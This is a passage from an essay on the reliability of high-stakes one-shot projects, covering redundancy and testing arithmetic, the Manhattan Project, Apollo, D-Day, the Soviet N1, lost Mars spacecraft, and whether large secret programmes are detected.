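| Redundancy | Faults that nobody found | Spare fuel channels at Hanford overcame the xenon | The explosion that cost Apollo 13 all three fuel cells |

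Most of the faults in the last column lay in connections between parts, or in conditions that earlier trials had not reproduced. One remedy is to have fewer connections. Low writes that only about 100 wires joined the Saturn V to the Apollo spacecraft, so one person could understand every effect of a change on either side. He guesses that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, times as many people.

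### Ten steps and their backups

Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So a plan made entirely of steps that will probably work will probably fail. Now give every step a backup that also works 90% of the time and fails independently. A step then fails only when both units do, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and the chance of overall success becomes

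$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Common-cause failures reduce this gain. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from something that also disables its partner. Shared causes then stop a step 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Each unit still fails on its own 9% of the time, so both do so together 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of the time. A step now fails about 1.81% of the time, and

$$(1 - 0.0181)^{10} \approx 0.83$$

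The tenth is only an illustration, but with it, shared causes account for more than half of the failed steps. Adding a third unit to every step, exposed to the same causes, raises the overall chance of success to about 90%. Further units add almost nothing, because the shared causes still stop 1% of steps, just as a third fuel cell did not help Apollo 13. Testing helps more in this example, raising the chance to 93% with only one backup per step if it halves every unit's failure rate, including failures from shared causes.

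Some steps, like firing the Moon lander's ascent engine, can't have a backup. If nine of the ten steps have independent backups and one has none, the chance that all ten succeed drops from 90% to 82%. The only way to recover the difference is to make that one step far more reliable than 90%, as NASA tried to do with the engine.

The calculation also treats the ten steps as unrelated, which can make its result too pessimistic. On 6 June, for example, the weather affected the bombing, the tanks and the boats together. When steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them succeed is higher than the product of their separate chances. A shared cause of failure is therefore bad for a unit and its backup, but for a chain of necessary steps it can be less harmful than separate causes.

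### Odds on paper and odds in use

Nobody running these projects knew the odds that a given step would work. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests, as Sylvain Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*.

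Calculated odds can be far from the actual ones. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the two for the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that NASA flew after Apollo. Early analyses put the risk of losing the crew anywhere from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000 per flight. Looking back after thirty years, analysts put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk was still about five times what a detailed analysis could have found at the time.

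The hindsight figures also come from a model, but one that was corrected after two fatal accidents. For uncrewed rockets, Benjamin and colleagues could count actual failures. The early risk of losing a Soviet Molniya or Soyuz rocket was about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for the American Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

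Ratios like these can greatly reduce a plan's chance of success. A plan with ten steps, each with a calculated 99% chance of working, has about a 90% chance of success. If each step actually fails five times as often as calculated, the plan's chance is about 60%.

Calculations can also be too pessimistic. During Apollo, a NASA analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%, and the agency's administrator ended the work because he feared the effect of such numbers on the public. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, argues that Apollo's success seemed to justify doing without such analysis, which led to a dangerous Shuttle design. If the 5% had applied to each landing attempt, the chance of six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. So either the figure was badly wrong or it described hardware that NASA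 later improved. Neither is a good reason to give up on calculation. Before the Challenger accident, Shuttle managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

Nuclear power suggests that such models go wrong by leaving risks out. The first detailed study of reactor safety predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world has had three in about 15,000. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the study covered the risk that caused Fukushima, but not the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island or the operators' actions at Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima alone gives a rate close to the prediction. One accident is weak evidence, but it fits what happened to Alison in the ball-and-cup exercise, where her physics was right for everything she had included.

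A model that nobody has checked against measurement deserves little confidence. Repeating a calculation, as the Los Alamos computers did, catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong input or a missing effect, which a measurement can reveal. The first direct measurement of the critical mass at Los Alamos came closer to the true value than years of refined calculation had.

Tests need correcting as well, as the Creutz test did. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, give a formula for how far an imperfect test should change a designer's mind. Take a design with a 10% chance of being the right one and a test that gives the correct verdict nine times in ten. If the design passes, the chance that it is right rises to

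$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Passing a second test raises it to 90%, but only if that test can go wrong independently of the first. Evidence can fail from a common cause, as hardware can, and repeating the Saturn V fuel line's ground tests in ordinary air would have repeated their mistake. A calculation and a test usually have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than passing the same test twice.

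### Several designs at once

When no model is reliable enough to predict which design will work, a project can develop several at the same time. Lenfle traces the idea to economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, who used the atomic bomb as an example in the 1950s. They found that the benefit of adding approaches falls quickly after three or four. For example, if each design independently has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75% with two designs, 88% with three and 94% with four, and a fifth adds only three points.

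This arithmetic assumes that the designs are rivals and that managers choose among them at the end. Lenfle's main finding is that the Manhattan Project started that way but stopped treating its designs as rivals, because none had succeeded by the summer of 1944. The project had a gun design that suited uranium but too little enriched uranium, and plutonium but no working bomb design for it.

For plutonium, Oppenheimer turned to implosion. For uranium, he suggested that Groves look again at thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project had rejected at the outset and the Navy had continued to study. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other methods could start from that slightly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn.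 Lenfle thinks this probably saved the uranium bomb. The methods could be combined because each needed only uranium from the one before, another case where simple connections helped.

Oppenheimer was also careful about closing options. In July 1944 he told Groves that the laboratory should wind down purification work for the plutonium gun so that it could resume within the next month and lose no more than a month, because the measurements were new and he thought people might have misinterpreted them.

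A model by Loch and colleagues can be used to work out when running trials side by side is worth the money. Suppose one of ten equally likely designs is right, and each test costs as much as one round of waiting for results. The cheapest plan is to test four designs, then three, then two, then one, stopping when the right one turns up. This costs as much as 8.5 tests on average, against 11 for testing them all at once or one at a time. If a round of waiting costs ten times as much as a test, testing all ten at once is cheapest. Groves was close to that situation, because he believed that time mattered more than money. Less reliable tests also favour testing in parallel, because there is less to learn from each result before starting the next test. The model assumes that exactly one design is right, but real projects can have several workable designs or none.

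Some evidence comes from a study of 58 start-ups, *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009). Planning for known risks was enough when the business was simple and its uncertainties foreseeable. Trial and error was most promising when important uncertainties were unforeseeable. When the business was also complex, trying several approaches in parallel worked best, provided that managers could wait to choose until they saw how each performed in the real market. One-shot projects can rarely meet that condition, because real performance appears only in the attempt itself. Los Alamos could meet most of it for the implosion bomb by using one device's plutonium in a test.

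*Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) argues that the projects that founded modern project management succeeded by trying several approaches in parallel and by trial and error. The profession later came to prefer fixed goals and formal phases. According to passages of the article reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), experienced managers reacted with distaste to the true story of the Manhattan Project.

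I would not take this as a general recipe. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) finds that the Navy's Polaris missile programme relied on tight control of the design process instead of exploring several solutions at once. *Has Megaproject management lost its way?* (Lenfle and Loch, 2017) concedes that the same methods may not reproduce some of the early successes, since big projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy. The Manhattan Project also had almost unlimited resources. Lenfle doesn't regard this as a weakness of his study, because it let managers try many strategies, but it means the case is little help in deciding which strategy to drop when money is short.

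### One history for each project

No one can rerun a project without one of its supports to see whether that support was decisive, but a few episodes come close. The best is Hanford, where the same reactor ran without its spare channels and then with them. At Omaha, two tank battalions faced the same sea and made opposite choices. Bales responded differently to the simulated and real computer alarms, but this comparison is less clear-cut because by the time of the real ones he had both Garman's list and more training.

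For Apollo's acceptance tests and the Normandy deception there is no such comparison, only estimates.

Several supports can be decisive in the same project if each is necessary, so calling one decisive doesn't mean it deserves most of the credit. Los Alamos might have carried on building a gun that could not work without the plutonium measurement, and it would have received its plutonium late if Hanford had not had spare channels. If each support were credited with everything that depended on it, the percentages would add up to more than 100.

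Near-misses provide useful but limited evidence. The snapped circuit breaker on Apollo 11 shows that a hazard existed and that the crew found a way around it, but not how often such things happen or how many other hazards happened not to appear that day. People can also read the same event as proof of resilience or as a sign of how close the mission came to disaster, and one event rarely settles which reading is right.

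A long run of successes can happen even when the risk is high. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, 24 Shuttle flights in a row would all succeed about 12% of the time, and the first 24 did. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and dropped substantially only after accidents made those causes obvious. Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the spacecraft and the total risk rose by about 80%. The earlier successes were weaker evidence about flights after that change, because they came from a slightly different vehicle.

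## Are these three projects typical or hand-picked?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and D-Day are famous largely because they worked. Suppose a hundred ambitious one-shot projects each had a 20% chance of success. About twenty would succeed, most of the books and films would be about those twenty, and anyone asked for three famous examples would probably name three successes. They would probably also name three successes if the chance had been 80%, so we can learn almost nothing about the success rate from three examples chosen because they succeeded.

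Even a random sample of three would be weak evidence. If each project succeeds independently with probability $p$, all three succeed with probability $p^3$. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out values of $p$ that make the observed result less than 5% likely:

$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \sqrt[3]{0.05} \approx 0.37$$

Three successes in three attempts would rule out only success rates below about 37%. Planners who failed half the time would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight. To learn more, we would need counts that include the failures.

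### Counts that include the failures

The largest count is in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, which reports on a database of more than 16,000 projects of all kinds, from dams to Olympic Games. About 48% met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

This low base rate is for a different kind of success. The Manhattan Project cost several times its early estimates, and the invasion of Normandy slipped by a month while the Allies gathered landing craft, but both the bomb and the landing succeeded. The extra money and time even helped, because they allowed for parallel designs and extra beaches.

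New rockets are a closer comparison, since a failed launch destroys the vehicle. Between 2006 and early 2025, eight American companies launched their first rocket meant to reach orbit, and seven failed: SpaceX's Falcon 1, Rocket Lab's Electron, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne, Astra's Rocket 3, Firefly's Alpha, ABL's RS1 and Relativity's Terran 1. Blue Origin's New Glenn succeeded, after the company had spent about ten years flying a smaller rocket to the edge of space.

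Experienced organisations have done much better. NASA's Saturn I, Saturn IB, Saturn V and Space Shuttle all succeeded on their first flights, as did the Atlas V, Delta IV and Falcon 9. But experienced organisations can still fail. Europe's Ariane 5 destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996 because its guidance units ran software from the slower Ariane 4. This was another common-cause failure, since the backup unit ran the same software and failed a fraction of a second before the main one.

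These rates partly reflect how much a team loses when a launch fails. Johnson (1995), in *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, records that the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, failed on its maiden flight in May 1957 and flew its full range by August. A team that can build another rocket in three months has good reason to launch early and learn from failures. The seven American start-ups were in a similar position while their money lasted. A project whose managers know they have only one attempt and prepare accordingly is therefore probably more likely to succeed than the start-ups' record suggests. Anyone without NASA's money and staff, however, would probably do worse than the Saturns did.

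### The N1

Another check is to look at projects that lacked one of the four supports. The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket, about as large as the Saturn V, flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time.

The N1's first stage had thirty engines. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet spaceflight, the stage was too big for engineers to fire it complete on the ground, so they had to use real flights to find faults in how the engines worked together. NASA had built a giant stand to fire a first stage of similar size. The N1's engines could also fire only once, so the factory tested a sample from each batch and installed the others unfired.

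The Soviet engineers did test other things. They fired the engines of the upper stages at a research centre outside Moscow, as Anatoly Zak shows on the same site. They also put a mock-up on the launch pad for 17 days of electrical tests, and in 1968 they took the first flight-ready rocket back for repairs after finding cracks in it, according to daviddarling.info's *N-1*. But they did not run a trial of the thirty engines together, with their pipes and control system.

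The table gives the usual account of each failure, with a judgement about whether a full ground firing would have exposed it.

| Flight | What went wrong | Would a ground firing have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down after about 70 seconds | Probably |
| July 1969 | An oxygen pump exploded just after lift-off, and the rocket fell back and wrecked the pad | Possibly |
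| June 1971 | The exhaust from the thirty engines made the rocket roll faster than it could correct | Probably not, since a stand holds the rocket still |
| November 1972 | A planned shutdown of the six central engines sent a pressure surge through the pipes | Probably |

So ground firing might have prevented two or three of the four failures, although the rocket might then have failed in some other way. Testing was not the only difference between the N1 and the Saturn V. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, lists managerial gridlock, technological limits and shortages that troubled the N1 project from the start. He also describes a feud between Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, and Valentin Glushko, the leading builder of rocket engines, which participants later blamed for the project's failure. The feud is connected to the missing test, because it meant Korolev had to get his engines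 from a less experienced bureau. That bureau built small engines, which is a large part of why the rocket needed thirty.

### The Iran hostage rescue

On 24 April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans Iranian revolutionaries were holding in Tehran. Eight helicopters took off from an aircraft carrier to meet transport aircraft at a landing site in the desert, and the plan needed at least six to continue. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning light indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade, one turned back in a dust cloud with failing instruments, and one reached the site with a broken hydraulic pump. With only five usable helicopters left, the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, and eight servicemen died.

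A panel of senior officers under Admiral James Holloway reviewed the mission that summer. It found that the force had rehearsed the mission's parts separately but never the whole, largely to preserve secrecy. Some people at the desert site didn't know who was in charge, which a full rehearsal would probably have revealed. Secrecy had also kept the weather forecasters from talking directly to the helicopter pilots, who weren't expecting the dust.

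The panel also thought that a planner without constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters. Suppose each helicopter had a 75% chance of being usable at the desert site, independently of the others. The chance of having at least six usable helicopters would be about 68% with eight and about 92% with ten. The real gain would have been smaller, because all of the helicopters flew through the same dust.

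The N1 and the rescue fit the idea that missing supports cause failures, but anyone looking for examples of it would choose them. Some projects lacked a support and still succeeded. The United States dropped Little Boy without a full test. In 1981, NASA put two astronauts on the Space Shuttle's first flight to orbit without first flying it there uncrewed. They came home safely, though analysts later put the risk of losing them at about 1 in 12. A fair test would compare many projects with and without each support, and nobody seems to have done this for one-shot projects.

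### Mars Observer

In 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argues that people will get only one try at controlling superhuman AI, cited two lost NASA spacecraft as projects that failed despite capable engineers and real preparation. The first was Mars Observer, launched in September 1992.

On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the spacecraft began to pressurise its fuel tanks, which involved firing small explosive valves. Controllers worried that the shock might damage the radio transmitter, so they had programmed the spacecraft to switch it off first. They expected 14 minutes of silence, but they never heard from the spacecraft again.

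NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) worked by elimination because there was no wreckage and no data. The board started with about 60 possible failures. It kept only those that the pressurisation could have triggered and that could have silenced the spacecraft within 14 minutes and kept it silent.

The most probable explanation was that the two propellants, which burn on contact, had mixed in a pipe. Two valves in a row, from different manufacturers, were supposed to stop the oxidiser from flowing backwards into the pipes that pressurised the tanks. The board thought that oxidiser had seeped through both valves during the 11-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes. Pressurising the tanks would then have pushed it into the fuel line, where the mixture would have burst the pipe and the escaping gas would have set the spacecraft spinning. Engineers at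 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, tested identical valves and found that one or two grams could have leaked through even if neither valve was faulty. The board calculated that a few tenths of a gram was enough to be a serious concern.

The board described this account as "supported (but not proven)". Most of the experiments that mixed the two propellants in similar pipes produced no pressure surge, though in one the pipe bulged. The board also did not rule out three other possible causes, including a short circuit in the power supply. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that the laboratory's own investigators reached much the same conclusions.

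Yudkowsky is right that no test on Earth would have reproduced 11 months in space exactly, but the board's findings are less favourable to the preparation than his example suggests. The spacecraft was adapted from a satellite built for Earth orbit, where the pipes stay warm and a small leak doesn't matter. NASA kept relying on that satellite's record after changing so much that the record no longer applied. The board criticised the testing of the spacecraft as a whole and found that designers had given up some of the propulsion system's redundancy to save a few pounds. After the loss, engineers simulated a failure of the main clock and found that the software did not transfer every function to the backup.

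The valve tests matter most because NASA could have run them before launch. They took place on Earth, lasted at most about 300 hours, and were enough to reveal the leak. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that somebody would first have had to think of testing the valves for slow leaks in the cold, which is easier in hindsight. But one of the board's recommendations didn't depend on foreseeing the fault. The board thought the controllers should have kept the transmitter on and pressurised the system in steps, checking the data after each one, which could well have let them detect and correct a dangerous failure in time.

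### Viking 1

The second spacecraft is the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for more than five years when its batteries began to fail. Engineers decided to change how the lander charged them. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, writes that controllers sent the new instructions on 19 November 1982 (other accounts say the 11th). The instructions overwrote the part of the computer's memory that told the antenna how to follow the Earth.

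The lander had two radio receivers, but one had already failed. The other worked only through that same antenna, so the mistake also kept the lander from receiving a correction. Engineers worked out where the antenna was probably pointing and sent commands for months, at one stage 30 every 20 minutes. NASA gave up in March 1983.

In January 1982 engineers had added one more backup in case the lander's last receiver failed. The lander would transmit on its own if it went about two months without hearing from Earth. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gives 5 May as the first date for such a transmission. But the backup used the same antenna, and contact never resumed.

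By then a small staff was running the mission. NASA had retired the computers that once sent commands automatically, and controllers at the ground stations were typing commands in by hand. Mudgway also mentions the steady loss of experienced people. Viking 1 therefore shows how a mature project can lose the preparation it started with. It is an odd example of a failed first attempt, because it landed successfully on NASA's first try at Mars, and the fatal mistake came years later, during maintenance.

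NASA lost another spacecraft to a similar mistake in 2006. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that an error in a June software update led the orbiter to run out of power in November. Staff had followed the standard procedures, but these were not good enough to catch the error.

### Was the Manhattan Project a fluke?

Some critics of big research programmes argue that the Manhattan Project was a fluke and that nobody should plan on repeating the bomb's first-time success. They point out that major inventions have usually taken hundreds or thousands of trials, including many failures of the complete machine. Governments have since launched many "new Manhattan Projects", such as the war on cancer and the pursuit of fusion power, and most have disappointed.

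The bomb did take a great deal of trial and error, but nearly all of it was on components. Richard Rhodes reports in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Los Alamos made more than 20,000 usable explosive castings. The laboratory had hundreds of failures before Trinity, but it could tolerate them because they used no plutonium.

The comparison with cancer and fusion also confuses two questions: whether a research programme will ever produce something worth trying at full scale, and whether the first full-scale trial will work. Luck mattered a lot for the first. Emilio Segrè, whose group's measurements ended work on the plutonium gun, later wrote that the whole effort would have come to nothing if a few properties of the nucleus had differed by a factor of two. But the laboratory measured those properties before it built the bomb, so unfavourable values would probably have led to a cancelled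 project rather than a failed test.

Later nuclear programmes provide evidence on the second question. Eight states have openly tested nuclear weapons, and the table gives the approximate yield of each state's first test in thousands of tons of TNT.

| State | First test | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 21 to 25 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 25 |
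| France | February 1960 | 60 to 70 |
| China | October 1964 | 22 |
| India | May 1974 | 12 officially, less by many outside estimates |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 40 officially for several devices together, about 10 by outside estimates |
| North Korea | October 2006 | Under 1 |

All eight tests produced a nuclear explosion, but North Korea's is best counted as a failure because its yield fell short of the roughly four kilotons it had reportedly told China to expect. Seven successes out of eight would rule out success rates below about 53%, by the same method that gave 37% for three out of three.

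That bound assumes the eight attempts were independent, but they weren't. The Soviet Union copied Fat Man from plans that its spies had obtained, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Every state after the first also knew that a bomb was possible, which may have been the most useful information of all. Still, the record makes it hard to believe that Trinity was unlikely to succeed.

Failures were more common when designers tried something unusual. In 1953 the new American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set off its first two devices, which used an experimental fuel. Each exploded with the force of only about 200 tons of TNT, and the first left part of its own tower standing. Britain's first attempt at a hydrogen bomb, in 1957, produced less than a third of the yield its designers wanted. Both countries could test again, and did. The states testing their first bomb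 had more at stake, and most of them chose a cautious design.

A bomb may also be easier to get right the first time than most machines. Trinity would have counted as a success at a third of its yield, whereas a lunar module with a third of the thrust it needed would have killed its crew.

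## Who noticed the preparations, and did it matter?

Preparation on the scale of the Manhattan Project, Apollo or D-Day requires people and buildings and makes noise, and in each case outsiders noticed some of it. This rarely changed the outcome, because noticing matters only if someone observes a trace, someone understands what it means, the news reaches a person able to act, and that person acts in time. Different people usually take these steps, so the response can fail between them even when each person does a reasonable job.

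### Half a million people and a secret

Atomic Archive puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at about 130,000 and compares its plant and payroll to those of the American car industry. Many workers stayed only briefly, and the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Ted Brown's construction company in Albuquerque had 200 men working at the Trinity site for thirty days at a stretch, and Carr reports that neither Brown nor his men knew its purpose. So hundreds of thousands of people could see some part of the project, but few could understand it.

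Even so, the project's official history lists more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was greater than the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago, which they judged harmless.

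The worst breach in the press came in March 1944, about seventeen months before Hiroshima, when the Cleveland Press printed an article about a "mystery town" directed by a "2nd Einstein". Its reporter John Raper had come across Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces the article.

Germany doesn't seem to have benefited from any of this. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US Department of Energy, finds that no German or Japanese spy got inside the project. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that the British or Americans were working on a bomb, but learned nothing more. One rumour, apparently from an agent in Lisbon, was that the Americans were threatening Dresden with an atomic bomb. In a recollection quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, said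 he had replied that such a weapon would need an enormous industrial effort and that he could not imagine the Americans had already made one. The project did need that effort, and its size, which should have made it easier to detect, made the rumour harder for a competent expert to believe.

### What Stalin knew

The Soviet Union did much better. Its intelligence service heard of British and American discussions about a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army took charge of the work. Early in the war, Georgii Flerov, a young physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, found signs of the work without spies while trying to keep up with research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He inferred that other countries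 had made the work secret because they were building a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

Three spies who worked at Los Alamos at the same time, unaware of each other's spying, later supplied the details. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist in the theoretical division, passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, also a physicist, confirmed and added to it, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed information through his wife and brother-in-law. A fourth spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

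The FBI and the Manhattan Project's security officers detected several Soviet approaches to scientists in Berkeley and Chicago. These successes may have made them overconfident. In 1944 the project's internal history wrongly claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. Aftergood (2014) found the claim on a newly declassified page and reported it in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

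Soviet observers had seen the project, understood it and told Stalin, but he started only a small programme, in late 1942 or early 1943. In 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still asking Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support, citing the "colossal development of this work abroad" in a letter held in the Wilson Center's archive. The full effort began after Hiroshima. OSTI estimates that espionage probably brought forward the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, by at least 12 to 18 months.

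That was a serious consequence, but it didn't stop the American bomb from working. Stalin was an ally in the war against Germany, and he wanted to copy the project rather than stop it. An enemy with the same information might have tried sabotage or bombing, though Germany had little that could reach the factories.

### A flash, a cover story and some spoiled film

The Army could not hide the Trinity explosion, so it had prepared two press releases. One said that an ammunition dump had blown up, and the other added gas shells to the story in case fallout forced an evacuation. Only the first was needed. On 17 July 1945 newspapers across the region carried an Associated Press story about the supposed accident. People had noticed the explosion as far away as Gallup, more than 200 miles from the site, and witnesses guessed that it was an exploding bomber, a meteor or an earthquake. Nobody outside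 the project had ever seen a nuclear explosion, so the ammunition dump story was at least as plausible as these guesses. It had to last only three weeks, until President Truman announced the Hiroshima bombing.

One company, the film manufacturer Kodak, worked out what had happened. It had packed some X-ray film in strawboard that a mill in Indiana made on 6 August, and after about two weeks the film showed fogged spots. Recycled paper containing traces of radium had caused this problem before, so Kodak had arranged for the mill to use carefully chosen materials. J. H. Webb, who investigated for Kodak, found that the spots gave off no alpha radiation, which ruled out the natural sources. Their radioactivity halved about every 30 days, which matched one product of nuclear fission. He concluded that fallout had drifted more than a thousand miles from New Mexico and entered the mill through its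 river water.

Webb's inference was excellent, but he made it after Truman had announced the bomb. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* adds that Webb waited until 1949 to publish because he recognised how sensitive the information was. Even if the film had fogged in July, a Kodak scientist would probably have told the American government, which already knew about the test.

### An invasion that everyone expected

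By the spring of 1944 the Germans knew an invasion was coming, and the Allies could not have hidden the troops and ships gathering in southern England. They needed to hide only the place and date.

They came close to losing both. When German torpedo boats attacked the ships of Exercise Tiger, ten of the officers missing afterwards knew the invasion plans. Any of them might have been a prisoner, so commanders considered changing the plans until searchers had recovered all ten bodies. In March, a packet of invasion papers that a sergeant had addressed to his sister by mistake had burst open in a Chicago sorting office. In April, an American general, Henry Miller, talked about the date at a London hotel, and Eisenhower demoted him and sent him home. In the weeks before D-Day, the answers to the Daily Telegraph's crosswords included Utah, Omaha, Overlord, Mulberry and Neptune, all code names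 from the invasion. Security officers questioned the schoolmaster who had set the crosswords and let him go.

None of these incidents appears to have given the Germans what they needed. The people who found the papers and overheard the general were on the Allied side and reported what they knew to their own authorities.

The Germans did get one real warning. Their intelligence service had learned that the BBC would broadcast two lines by the French poet Paul Verlaine to alert a Resistance group, and that the second would mean an invasion within about 48 hours. On the evening of 5 June, German listeners heard the second line, understood it and passed it up within hours. The Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas de Calais, went on alert, but the Seventh Army in Normandy did not, and nobody with authority over the whole coast acted on the message. There had been false alarms before, the weather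 was bad, and some senior officers doubted that the Allies would announce an invasion on the radio.

The Allies had to hide the date only until their landing craft were in sight, but they had to mislead the Germans about the place for longer, because the Fortitude deception was meant to hold German reserves near the Pas de Calais after the landings had begun.

### Apollo in public, the N1 in secret

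Apollo's aims were almost entirely public. President Kennedy announced the goal and the deadline in 1961, Congress debated the money, and television showed the launches. The Soviet Union could follow the preparations but could respond only by trying to reach the Moon first. Its astronomers also tracked the landing. Hagen (2022) notes in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this tracking is strong evidence against the theory that NASA faked the landing, because some of the people watching had good reason to expose a hoax.

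The Soviet Union treated its Moon rocket, the N1, as a secret, and its officials did not admit until 1989 that they had tried to land people on the Moon. American intelligence had known for most of that time. Satellites photographed the launch site during construction, and in December 1967 one photographed a full-size mock-up on the pad during electrical tests. After the N1 explosion of July 1969, satellite pictures showed the wrecked pad.

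In 1968 the CIA warned that the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon, and NASA's leaders knew of the warning when they decided to send Apollo 8 there. Historians disagree about how much it influenced them. NASA also had good engineering reasons for the flight, so the warning may only have made the decision easier. American knowledge of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, played no part in its failure, which was due to its engineering.

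### Programmes that stayed hidden

The three famous projects needed secrecy for a few years at most. Some governments have hidden weapons programmes for much longer, even from rivals who were looking for them.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States publicly raised suspicions within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994 a team of American and Russian researchers showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Western governments had seen strong evidence of the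 programme in 1979, but it also fitted an innocent explanation, and they grasped the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Iraq worked on enriching uranium through the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which Lawrence's laboratory had developed for the Manhattan Project and other countries had long regarded as obsolete. The American target list included two nuclear sites when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. Outside governments had known that Iraq wanted a bomb, but for most of a decade they missed how and where it was trying to make one.

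In 2002 American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq still had weapons programmes it had abandoned. The American commission that reviewed this error thought the surprise of 1991 had contributed to it. Observers who become quicker to see a threat also raise more false alarms, which make the next true one easier to ignore, as happened on the coast of France in June 1944.

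The United States detected apparent preparations for an Indian nuclear test in 1995 but missed those at the same site in 1998. In December 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a test, the American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and no test followed. In March 1998 a party that had campaigned on making India a nuclear power took office. India tested on 11 May, and Washington learned of it from the Indian prime minister's announcement. According to press reports at the time, satellite pictures from hours earlier showed the preparations, but no analyst looked at them until it was too late. Few people had expected to find anything. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that analysts had assumed the new government would see its interests as Washington did.

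### How long can a large group keep a secret?

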